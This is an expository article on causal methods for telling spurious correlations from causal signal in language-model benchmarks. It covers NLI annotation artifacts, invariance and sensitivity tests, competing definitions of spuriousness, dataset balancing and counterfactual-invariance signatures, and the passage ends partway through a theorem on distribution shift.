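# Causal methods for evaluating language models: telling spurious correlation from causal signal in benchmarks

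## What a benchmark score measures and the causal terms needed to question it

Researchers compare language models mostly by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with reference answers. A model's score is usually its accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly. A model can score high by using the skill the benchmark's designers had in mind, or by relying on some other feature of the items that happens to predict the right answers. Causal evaluation is a family of methods for telling these apart, in which an evaluator changes, removes or controls a feature of the test items and measures the effect on the model's answers.

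### What accuracy rewards

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, which fixes what the model has to predict; a dataset with training and evaluation portions; a metric; and a public leaderboard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a benchmark by its purpose, as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school word problems that stands for multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, and only 53.4% of them presented evidence of construct validity.

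What a score measures directly is narrower. Take a model f and n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which is one minus its accuracy. This number estimates the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average error on fresh items from the same distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the estimate to be sound. The test items must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; they must be independent draws from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them. A claim that the model can reason, or that it will do well on text from elsewhere, needs further assumptions.

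The standard way to meet these conditions is to collect one body of data and split it at random into a training set and a test set. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) points out that any correlation in the training set will then hold approximately in the test set too, so a model that picks it up gains accuracy even if the correlation has nothing to do with the task. Accuracy counts right answers regardless of how the model reached them, so two features that predict the answer equally well raise accuracy equally.

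*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would sort these pictures correctly. A test set from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned, because all three work there too. The network had learned location, and it fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places. A rule that scores well on a benchmark but fails when the correlation behind it changes is called a shortcut. Such a change is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is later used on.

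Large language models train on huge crawls of the web, so their training data is less closely tied to a benchmark's test set than in a traditional train-test split. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, evaluators therefore neither know nor control what data a model was trained on. That data may include the test items, a problem known as contamination. A model can also pick up a benchmark's cues without formal training on it, for instance from copies of the training set online or from sample items in the prompt.

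### Natural language inference and the word "not"

Much of the early evidence on shortcuts in language data comes from natural language inference (NLI). An NLI item consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral").

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the best-known collection. Paid online crowd workers read the caption of a photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, with 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. No original photo caption occurs in more than one portion, so a model can't recognise a test caption from its training data, but the workers'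 habits appear in all three portions.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an item that shows one of these habits. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the entailment, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", and for the contradiction, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Negating the premise is a quick way to write something false, and few workers would use "not" when they need something true, so "not" came to signal contradiction. This is not a valid rule of inference, since "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping", to use Linzen's example.

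Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, measured how strongly negation words are associated with contradiction in MultiNLI, a later corpus that covers more genres. In a sample with equal numbers of each label, 31.6% of the contradictions had a negation word in the hypothesis. Among all hypotheses with such a word, 53% were contradictions, compared with the one third expected if negation were unrelated to the label. The odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high with a negation word as without one. A classifier can combine cues like this, and Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple one could label about 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone.

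NLI is no longer a central benchmark. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that, of the papers announcing large language models, only GPT-3's had reported an NLI score. The problem with cues does not depend on the task, though, and a simplified NLI test with two labels is enough to work through it.

A hypothetical benchmark has 500 contradictions and 500 entailments, and the word "not" occurs in 450 of the contradictions and 50 of the entailments. A model that reads only this cue, answering "contradiction" when it finds "not" and "entailment" otherwise, scores 90%. A second model compares the two sentences in each item and scores 85%, and its error rate is the same for both labels, with or without "not". The second model looks worse on this benchmark. Chance does not explain the gap, because the standard error of each score is only about one percentage point. A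 larger test set from the same source would only confirm the ranking.

The ranking reverses on items where "not" is equally common under both labels, or where it appears mostly in items labelled entailment. A third model, which follows the cue on a random half of the items and does the task on the rest, scores between the other two.

| Model | Cue agrees with label on 90% of items | Cue agrees on 50% | Cue agrees on 10% |
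|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the cue | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Does the task | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half cue, half task | 87.5% | 67.5% | 47.5% |

If the cue agreed with the label on exactly 85% of the items, all three models would score 85%, and accuracy could not distinguish them.

An evaluator who already suspects "not" can tell the two models apart using the 100 of the original 1,000 items where cue and label disagree. The cue-reader gets all 100 wrong, while the second model gets 85 right. Comparing a model's answers on items with and without the cue would be misleading, because the second model's answers correlate strongly with "not" even though it does not use the word. It answers "contradiction" on 78% of the items with "not" and 22% of the others, because most of the items with "not" are contradictions.

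### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal inference has terms for describing the difference between correlation and causal dependence. In a causal graph, variables are points, and an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly causes. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) defines three positions that a third variable can take relative to two others. A confounder causes both, a collider is caused by both, and a mediator lies on the path from one to the other.

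*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates confounding with a medical research centre that wants to detect a diagnosis from doctors' notes. The notes come from several hospitals, which differ in how common the condition is and in how their doctors write. The centre trains a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, and finds that it is less accurate on notes from hospitals outside the training set. The classifier had given weight to features such as formatting markers. In the causal graph, arrows run from the diagnosis and the hospital to the note, and from the note to the classifier's prediction. The hospital is also associated with the diagnosis, because its location or speciality affects which patients it sees, so it is a confounder between writing style and diagnosis.

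Suppose two hospitals each contribute 500 notes to a benchmark. The first is a specialist centre where 80% of patients have the condition and every note opens with a standard header. At the second, 20% have the condition and no note has the header. A rule that predicts the condition when the header is present, and its absence otherwise, is right for 80% of the pooled notes. Within either hospital, the header doesn't help identify who has the condition, because either every note has it or none do. At a third hospital, where every note has the header and 20% of patients have the condition, the rule is right only 20% of the time.

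Selection, the choice of which items enter the data, also produces correlations. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a set of film reviews that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, then genre predicts the rating in this sample, even if it does not among films in general. Inclusion in the data is a collider because genre and quality both affect it. Another of their examples fits the definition of a mediator. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed product review, which other customers then find more helpful. The detail carries the effect of enthusiasm on helpfulness, so it would be a mistake to treat their association as an accident of the data.

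An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, rather than observing that it has that value. An evaluator who observes the header in a note can infer that the patient was probably at the specialist centre and is therefore more likely to be ill. Adding the header by hand gives no information about the patient, so if the prediction changes, the header caused the change. To test "not" in the same way, suppose an evaluator rewrites all 1,000 items once with the word and once without it, keeping the relation between the sentences the same. The model that does the task now answers "contradiction" on half of the items in both versions, whereas under observation it did so on 78% of items with the word and 22% without. The cue-reader answers "contradiction" on 100% of items with the word and 0% without it.

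Ravuru and Srivastava ran an experiment of this type on two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, after training both on MultiNLI. One language model rewrote items to remove a cue while preserving the label, and another checked the result. Removing negation words lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by 7.9 percentage points on average, which suggests that the classifiers relied partly on the cue. This figure is an upper limit because an edit often removed several cues together. The classifiers differed on one pattern, in which an absolute word such as "all" appears in one sentence and its opposite, such as "never", appears in the other. The pattern had an odds ratio of 8.05 with contradiction. Removing it moved BERT's predictions by about ten points but had no clear effect on RoBERTa's, so only BERT used the correlation, although it was present in the training data for both.

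A counterfactual describes how a single item would have differed under another condition, such as what this note would have said if the same patient, with the same diagnosis, had gone to the other hospital. Feder and colleagues write X(z) for the text as it would have been with the hospital set to z, and f(X(z)) for the classifier's prediction on that text. In medicine, nobody can observe one patient both with and without a treatment. We can run a model on both versions of a text, but producing the second version is difficult. The two should form a counterfactual pair, which differs only in one chosen property and its consequences. Those consequences can be disputed. When an editor turns an American text into a British one, "colors" must become "colours", but Feder and colleagues ask whether "congress" should also become "parliament". The answer depends on whether where a text was written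 affects its meaning as well as its spelling.

### Invariance tests and sensitivity tests

Feder and colleagues use these terms to state two conditions under which a spurious correlation arises. First, some factor Z is informative, in the training data, about both the text X and the label Y. Second, Y and Z depend on each other in a way that need not hold in general. The hospital and the workers' habit of negating the premise both meet these conditions. The habit links "not" to contradiction in crowdsourced data, but not in text that people write for other reasons. The word "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but its relation to the rating is directly causal, so Feder and colleagues do not call the correlation spurious. Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a feature can be spurious under one of two other definitions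 but not under the other.

This framing leads to two kinds of test, both of which examine how the model would answer a counterfactual input. An invariance test changes a property Z that the analyst believes has no causal effect on the label, then compares f(X(z)) with f(X(z′)) to check that the model's answer stays the same. For the bamboo seller, an evaluator could replace "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" with "A woman is giving all of her sticks away for free". Both sentences contradict the premise, so the answer should stay the same, but the cue-reader changes it.

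A sensitivity test makes a small change that alters the correct answer and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. The evaluator changes Y and holds the other influences on the text constant. "A woman is not giving her sticks away for free" keeps the word "not" but follows from the premise. The cue-reader answers "contradiction" to both this sentence and the worker's original, so it gets one of them wrong. Any model that relies only on spurious features will fail the same way, since those features are identical in both versions.

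Neither invariance tests nor sensitivity tests are enough alone. A model that answers "contradiction" to everything passes every invariance test. If there are only two labels, a model that switches its answer after any edit passes every sensitivity test in which its first answer was right.

### Causal tests of models and tests of causal reasoning

A separate line of research tests whether language models can reason about causes. Jin's thesis contains both kinds of work. Its Corr2Cause benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of statements about which variables correlate. Another chapter varies the numbers, operations and wording of arithmetic problems to measure how each affects the model's answers, which is a causal study of the model even though the problems aren't about causation. A model could do badly at Corr2Cause and still solve arithmetic problems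 without shortcuts. Tests of causal reasoning can also contain shortcuts. *CausalFlip* (2026) pairs similar questions that have opposite answers and uses one for training and the other for testing, so a model that relies on resemblance to the training question gets the test question wrong.

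## When a correlation between a word and a label is spurious

Before running an invariance test, an evaluator has to decide which features should not affect the model's output. Researchers often do this without a formal criterion. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found very few papers that defined spuriousness causally. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it could do harm. Language data has two more precise definitions, one based on probabilities and one on causes, which often classify the same word differently.

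### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the stricter definition in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single word should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task, because the words around it can always change what it contributes. "Amazing" mostly appears in favourable reviews, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically. They call a task a competency problem if p(y | xᵢ) = 1/|Y| for every feature xᵢ and every label y, where |Y| is the number of labels. In three-way NLI, the examples containing a given word should therefore be split equally among the three labels. Under this definition, any departure from an equal split is an artefact, whether it links "cat" to contradiction or "amazing" to praise.

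Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews. They are concerned with tests of whether a machine understands language, because a model can pass such a test by reading isolated words, without combining them into a meaning.

They model annotator bias as rejection sampling. Suppose a person draws texts from an unbiased pool, in which half of the texts containing "amazing" are positive. Whenever a negative text with the word comes up, the person throws it back with probability r and draws again. Positive texts with the word then enter the dataset in proportion to 1/2 and negative ones in proportion to (1 − r)/2, so

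p(positive | "amazing") = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

This is 0.5 when r = 0, two thirds when r = 0.5, and 1 when r = 1. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that annotators work this way, only that the result resembles what biased annotators produce. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data by the same procedure doesn't change the bias but does make it easier to detect.

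Their test for an artefact compares the observed share p̂ of a word's n occurrences that carry a given label with the share p₀ expected without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

For SNLI, they set p₀ to 1/3 and used a significance level of 0.01, divided by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary to correct for the number of tests. The resulting threshold is about z = 5. A word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 57% of the time to reach it, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. Earlier audits had in effect ranked words by p̂ alone, with an arbitrary cut-off for rare words. The z-test flags many more words, including common ones such as "for" and "to" (associated with neutral) and "there" and "near" (associated with entailment).

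These weaker correlations also affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a classifier trained on SNLI one word at a time. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the average predicted probability of their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the results may not reflect how the classifier treats the same words in a sentence.

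### Eisenstein's toy grammar

Under the causal definition, a correlation between a word and a label is spurious if changing the word would not change the label. Eisenstein uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing" to contrast this with Gardner and colleagues' definition. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment, so under their definition both count as artefacts in a competency problem. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

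He works this out in a small grammar that generates sentences in three parts: a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment. The grammar first picks a food and a sentiment together, and a parameter α sets how strongly the two go together. Pizza with positive sentiment and sushi with negative sentiment each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite pairings each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, the four probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

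P(positive | pizza) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

We intervene by writing "pizza" into every sentence and leaving the other words unchanged. Half of the sentences were positive before the intervention (0.4 + 0.1), and half still are, so P(positive | do(pizza)) = 0.5. The word predicts the label without affecting it. A model that uses only the food word scores 80% on this data and 20% on data where α is −0.6.

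Two more parameters, β₊ and β₋, control negation. A positive sentence takes the form "was delicious" with probability β₊ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative sentence takes the form "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and "wasn't delicious" otherwise. If both parameters are 1/2, each of the four forms makes up a quarter of the data. "Delicious" and "wasn't" then each occur equally often in positive and negative sentences. Neither word predicts the label by itself, but swapping "delicious" with "disappointing", or "was" with "wasn't", reverses the sentiment of any sentence.

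Few reviewers negate half of their sentences. If β₊ and β₋ are both 0.9, "wasn't" still does not predict the label, but 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. This can happen without any annotator bias. Every word in the grammar is uninformative only if α = 0 and both β parameters are exactly 1/2, and Eisenstein points out that a larger grammar would need more such coincidences.

| Word | Positive share when β₊ = β₋ = 0.5 | Positive share when β₊ = β₋ = 0.9 | Effect of changing the word |
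|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" (α = 0.6) | 80% | 80% | None |
| "delicious" | 50% | 90% | Reverses the sentiment |
| "wasn't" | 50% | 50% | Reverses the sentiment |

A filter based only on correlations would therefore flag "delicious" ahead of "pizza" when negation is rare. It would pass "wasn't" in both columns, but that doesn't show that the word has no effect on the label. The filter can still produce a shortlist, because in Eisenstein's analysis a word must correlate with the label for the correlation to be spurious in the causal sense. Distinguishing "pizza" from "delicious" on that list requires something other than correlation.

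The causal definition also misses some shortcuts. A model that reads only "delicious" scores 90% when β₊ and β₋ are 0.9 and 50% when they are 0.5, so it relies on a shortcut even though the word does affect the label. Eisenstein expects non-causal correlations to be less stable because how often people say things varies between domains more than what their words mean, but the rate of negation also depends on how often people say things. An evaluator who cleared every causally relevant word would miss this shortcut, while one using Gardner and colleagues' definition would catch it.

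### Necessary and sufficient features

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words that are needed to determine it but are not enough on their own. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", any other director's name would leave the sentiment positive, so a model should ignore the name. In an NLI item whose premise describes a differential compounding over time, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but nobody could work that out with the "not" blanked out. A model therefore has to use the "not", though it should not rely on that word alone.

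Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the feature in an item with both the feature and the label would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an item with neither would produce the label. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. A feature with low PS is irrelevant if its PN is also low, and necessary if its PN is high. They concede that almost every feature in language is spurious to some degree under this definition, because context can nearly always change its effect.

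To estimate the probability of necessity (PN), the chance that changing a feature would change the label, the researchers had a language model replace the feature with a different word, then relabelled the edited examples themselves. On a random sample of 20 examples, PN was 0.8 for negation words and 0.7 for lexical overlap (words shared by the premise and hypothesis). It was 0 for a pair of exclamation marks they had added to the data as a cue for "neutral". These figures are rough because the sample is small, but the gap between 0.7 and 0 is wide.

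The case for sufficiency is weaker. Joshi and colleagues don't estimate PS, but infer that it is low for overlap because many high-overlap items are not entailments. The formula also gives an odd result in Eisenstein's grammar. With one favourable and one unfavourable adjective, every negative sentence without "delicious" contains "was disappointing", and replacing "disappointing" with "delicious" always makes the sentence positive. PS is therefore 1 and spuriousness is 0, even when β₊ and β₋ are 0.5 and a model that uses only this word does no better than chance.

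An invariance test suits an irrelevant feature, but for a necessary one the evaluator has to keep the feature and change the words around it, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI on items with high overlap but no entailment. It got 93.6% right on items from MultiNLI's own development set and 56.2% on items from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS items also require understanding constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice and adverbs like "probably". Those constructions may account for part of the low score, so it may overstate how much the model depends on overlap.

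### The argument over balancing datasets

A common remedy for spurious correlations is to balance the data by adding or removing items until a feature no longer predicts the label. Gardner and colleagues report some evidence for this from a subset of SNLI, which earlier researchers had built by selecting items that were ambiguous for a model. The subset contained far fewer artefacts than a random sample of the same size, and the earlier researchers had found that models trained on it generalised better.

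*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) replies that balancing words is not enough. If context can change the meaning of any word, it can also change that of any phrase. Its example is a training set of four texts: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

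Balancing pairs of words would block that shortcut but leave the same problem with triples. If we keep balancing longer combinations, up to the length of the longest text, the combination is eventually the text itself. Every text then has to appear equally often with every label, which leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

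Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that anyone should want a fully balanced dataset. Readers fill in what writers leave unsaid with defaults, for instance that people are happy to receive a gift. Every default has exceptions, so strict balancing would remove them all, and a model trained on the result would have no defaults to use when a text is vague. Schwartz and Stanovsky think a model should not have defaults based on social stereotypes, and they accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. Their alternatives include training on data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and letting models decline to answer. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", and it answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased.

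The point about lost knowledge applies to training data. Balancing a test set removes nothing from a model that has already been trained, but it changes the meaning of the score, which now reflects performance on data where the default is wrong as often as it is right.

Even in training, the effect of balancing depends on the kind of feature. Joshi and colleagues trained models on one group of items, with the labels balanced, and tested them on another. When the groups differed only in the planted exclamation marks, accuracy was about the same on both. But models trained on high-overlap items did badly on low-overlap ones, particularly entailments, although overlap had never predicted the label in their training data. The two groups require different knowledge; a low-overlap entailment, for example, might depend on knowing that northern Canada is cold.

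Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that the causal graph determines whether balancing works. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, they balanced the training data for one cue, the colour of some added noise, but left in a second cue, a green cross, that was also correlated with the label. The model's accuracy was 76.9% on data like its training set and 64.7% on data where neither cue predicted the label. Anyone balancing a dataset therefore has to know every important cue beforehand.

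### What an automatic audit has to assume

Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. If he is right, no program can find the spurious correlations in a benchmark from its texts and labels alone.

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a result that supports him. In their example, a label Y and two features X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1. In the pooled data, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ matches it 85% of the time. In one process that could have produced these data, X₁ causes the label, and X₂ is a by-product of the label that matches it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In another, X₂ causes the label, and X₁ is a by-product that matches it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Under both processes, both features match in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and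 neither in 3.75%. The pooled data are therefore the same, and no analysis of them can show which feature is spurious. Lin and colleagues prove that an alternative process like this exists very generally.

They also built the two cases as image datasets. In the first, the shape of a digit determined the label and its colour was spurious, and in the second the roles were reversed. A method that tries to infer which half of the data each image came from scored 67.2% on the first test set and 17.8% on the second, because its built-in assumptions suited only the first case. A method that was given this information scored 66.4% and 84.7%. This suggests that useful domain knowledge can take fairly little effort to collect. If the people who collect a dataset record the source or date of each item, an auditor can check which correlations hold steady across sources.

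*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) is a partial exception to Eisenstein's conclusion. It estimates a word's effect on the label from ordinary labelled text by comparing texts that differ in the word but match in everything else. In Eisenstein's grammar, "the pizza was delicious" and "the sushi was delicious" are both positive, and the texts in every other matched pair also have the same label, so the estimated effect of "pizza" is zero. A program could calculate this from the data without being told anything about food.

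Estimating a word's effect on the label from existing text would require two assumptions. The first is that the label depends only on the text, as it does when annotators read the whole text and then choose a label. This rules out by-products of the label like those in Lin and colleagues' example, and assuming it requires causal knowledge about how people made the dataset. The second assumption is overlap, which means that every context has some chance of occurring both with and without the word. If α were 1, every pizza sentence would be positive and every sushi sentence negative, so there would be no pairs to compare. Real text often comes close to this. Bansal and Sharma give the example of "kill", which hardly ever occurs in a description of a happy event. Their estimator is designed to cope better with low overlap, but it can't supply comparisons that the data lacks. *Identifying Spurious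 Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), which matches similar sentences for the same purpose, also warns that good matches may not exist.

Estimating a word's effect on the label does not settle how a model should use the word. Film reviewers often include a rating such as "8/10", which some researchers regard as a spurious cue. Bansal and Sharma argue that the rating is useful when the rest of the review is ambiguous but misleading when the rest is clearly hostile. If annotators were prejudiced, a word may also have a real effect on their labels that a model should not copy. For such cases, Bansal and Sharma let the user set the target effect to zero by hand.

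The most automated audit so far, by Ravuru and Srivastava, gets its domain knowledge from language models. Their program prompts one model for surface patterns that recur in the texts but are not logically necessary for the task. It keeps those that correlate with a label in two separate portions of the data, then tests whether a classifier relies on them. The tests confirmed reliance on nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. On a dataset of toxic comments, retraining a classifier with groups based on these patterns brought accuracy for the worst-served group to 70.1%, the same as with demographic labels that people assigned by hand. So a language model's judgement can sometimes replace a person's, but any mistake it makes about what the task requires becomes a mistake in the audit.

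Whether negation affects the label depends on what an edit holds constant. When Joshi and colleagues replaced a negation word with another word that fitted the sentence, the label usually changed, so by that test negation does affect it. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits keep the label the same by design, so they show no effect. An auditor therefore has to choose what to hold constant before applying the causal definition.

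Applying Joshi and colleagues' method to every word in SNLI would be expensive. With 20 edited examples for each of the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, it would need 560,000 human labels, almost as many as there are sentence pairs in the corpus. Checking only the words that correlate with a label would reduce that number, but in a corpus as large as SNLI, even "for" and "to" would pass the filter.

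## What passing a perturbation test guarantees about new data

Veitch and colleagues worked out conditions under which a model that passes an invariance test will also keep its accuracy on data from another source. These conditions depend on how the data came about, and in particular on whether the text or the label came first.

### Counterfactual invariance

As before, X(z) is the text as it would have been with an irrelevant property Z set to z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

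f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′ and for every text, apart from cases with probability zero. A perturbation test checks this equation on a sample of edited texts, so a pass is evidence of invariance but not proof.

In one of Veitch and colleagues' examples, a shopping site wants to predict how many "helpful" votes (Y) a review will get from its text (X). Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, and the site would like the model to ignore sentiment (Z). They divide the text into three parts according to their causal relations:

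- the part that sentiment does not influence, such as the topic, which may affect the votes;
- the part that does not influence the votes, such as a stock phrase of praise that readers skip;
- the part that sentiment influences and that in turn influences the votes, such as the extra detail an enthusiastic reviewer adds.

A model is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the first of these parts, though nobody has to locate the parts in an actual review. Such a model has to ignore the extra detail, even though detail makes a review more helpful. Swapping only adjectives leaves the detail unchanged, so a model that relies on detail could pass that test without being counterfactually invariant.

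### Whether the text or the label came first

Readers vote on a review after reading it, so the text causes the label, and predicting votes from text is prediction in the causal direction. In Veitch and colleagues' second example, a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, and its prediction changes when an evaluator replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor. This is anti-causal prediction, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text and the model has to infer a cause from its effect.

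Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, offer a rule of thumb for telling whether a task is causal (predicting effect from cause) or anti-causal (predicting cause from effect). If people produced either the input or the output first and then produced the other in response to it, the first is usually the cause. Linguists annotate a sentence after someone has written it, so predicting their annotations is causal. Question answering can be causal or anti-causal, depending on the dataset. For SQuAD, annotators started from a passage containing the answer and then wrote a question, so predicting the answer is anti-causal. For Natural Questions, the questions, such as search queries, came first and the answers were added afterwards, so the same task is causal. NLI corpora such as SNLI and MultiNLI are anti-causal, because workers wrote each hypothesis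 to fit a given label.

Jin and colleagues also looked for evidence that causal direction affects learning. Extra unlabeled texts should help more in anti-causal tasks, where the labels cause the texts and so the texts contain information about the labels. In 50 published anti-causal results, such texts raised scores by 1.70 points on average, compared with 0.04 points in 55 causal ones. Adapting a model to a new domain should work better in causal tasks, because the process leading from text to label can stay the same when the texts change. The average gain was 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 in 11 anti-causal ones. Both differences fit the theory, but the comparisons mix many tasks and methods, and Jin and colleagues warn that selective publication may have affected the results.

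### Signatures of invariance in ordinary data

Most datasets contain no counterfactual pairs, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions, called signatures, that every invariant model must meet on ordinary data that records Z or a stand-in for it. Which signature applies depends on the causal direction and on whether Z and Y are associated through a common cause (confounding) or through the choice of which items to include (selection).

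| How the data arose | Signature of an invariant model |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| The text causes the label; confounding but no selection | f(X) is independent of Z |
| The text causes the label; selection but no confounding; the association is purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

"Purely spurious" means that once we know Z and the part of the text that Z does not influence, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

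The two hospitals from the first section, where 80% and 20% of patients have the condition, illustrate the anti-causal case. Suppose a classifier ignores the hospital's writing style and flags 95% of the ill patients and 25% of the healthy ones at either site. Its predictions are independent of the hospital given the diagnosis, but not overall, because it flags 81% of all patients at the first hospital and 39% at the second. Overall independence is the wrong signature to enforce here. A classifier with the same two rates at both sites can flag equal shares of patients only if the two rates are equal, and then its predictions carry no information about the diagnosis.

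The situation reverses with helpfulness votes. Suppose that people who buy books write more positive reviews than people who buy clothes, and also click "helpful" more readily. If clarity is unrelated to the product, a model that uses only how clearly a review is written will have the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews. Among reviews with many votes, however, negative ones are more often about clothes, where votes are harder to get, so more of them are clearly written. Once we hold votes fixed, the model's predictions correlate with sentiment even though the model ignores sentiment.

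Developers can use the signatures in training by adding a penalty to the usual loss. Veitch and colleagues based the penalty on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when they are the same. The marginal penalty compares the model's predictions on all items with Z = 0 to its predictions on all items with Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each label.

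### Why the signatures are not sufficient

A model can satisfy the right signature and still change its answers when Z changes, because the signature constrains only the distribution of predictions, whereas invariance requires the prediction for each item to stay the same. Suppose two models each label half of all comedies and half of all romances positive, so their predictions are independent of genre. If any film's genre were different, the first model would give it the same label and the second would reverse the label. Veitch and colleagues add that the signature can hold by accident when the training data lacks some values of Z, or when the causal graph omits a common cause of Z and the text.

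*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that independence conditions alone put no lower limit on how often a model's predictions stay the same when an attribute, such as a film's genre, is changed. The share of films that receive each label can set a limit. If a model labels 90% of films positive in both genres, changing the genre can reverse at most 20% of its labels, because each reversed film must be negative under one of the genres and only 10% are negative under each. If the model labels 50% positive in both genres, anything from no reversals to complete reversal fits the data.

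Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, reach a more favourable result by assuming that causal effects never cancel out exactly. If the association is also purely spurious, the signature for each of three causal structures is equivalent to invariance. In the one structure not listed above, selection depends on the text and on Z, the text causes the label, and the signature is that Y is independent of Z given the prediction. The assumption of no exact cancellation is harder to defend for a model trained with a penalty, because the penalty rewards independence even when it comes from cancellation. The second film model achieves independence this way, by reversing as many labels in one direction as in the other.

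Checking actual counterfactual pairs avoids this gap. The signatures are useful mainly when nobody can produce such pairs reliably.

### The theorem about distribution shift

Veitch and colleagues' main theorem concerns a training distribution and a new one with the same causal structure and the same frequency of each label. Only the non-causal association between Z and Y may change, either because the confounder has a different distribution or because a different selection rule applies. For example, books may be rare in the training data and common later, or the model may later have to handle films with too few reviews to be in the training data.

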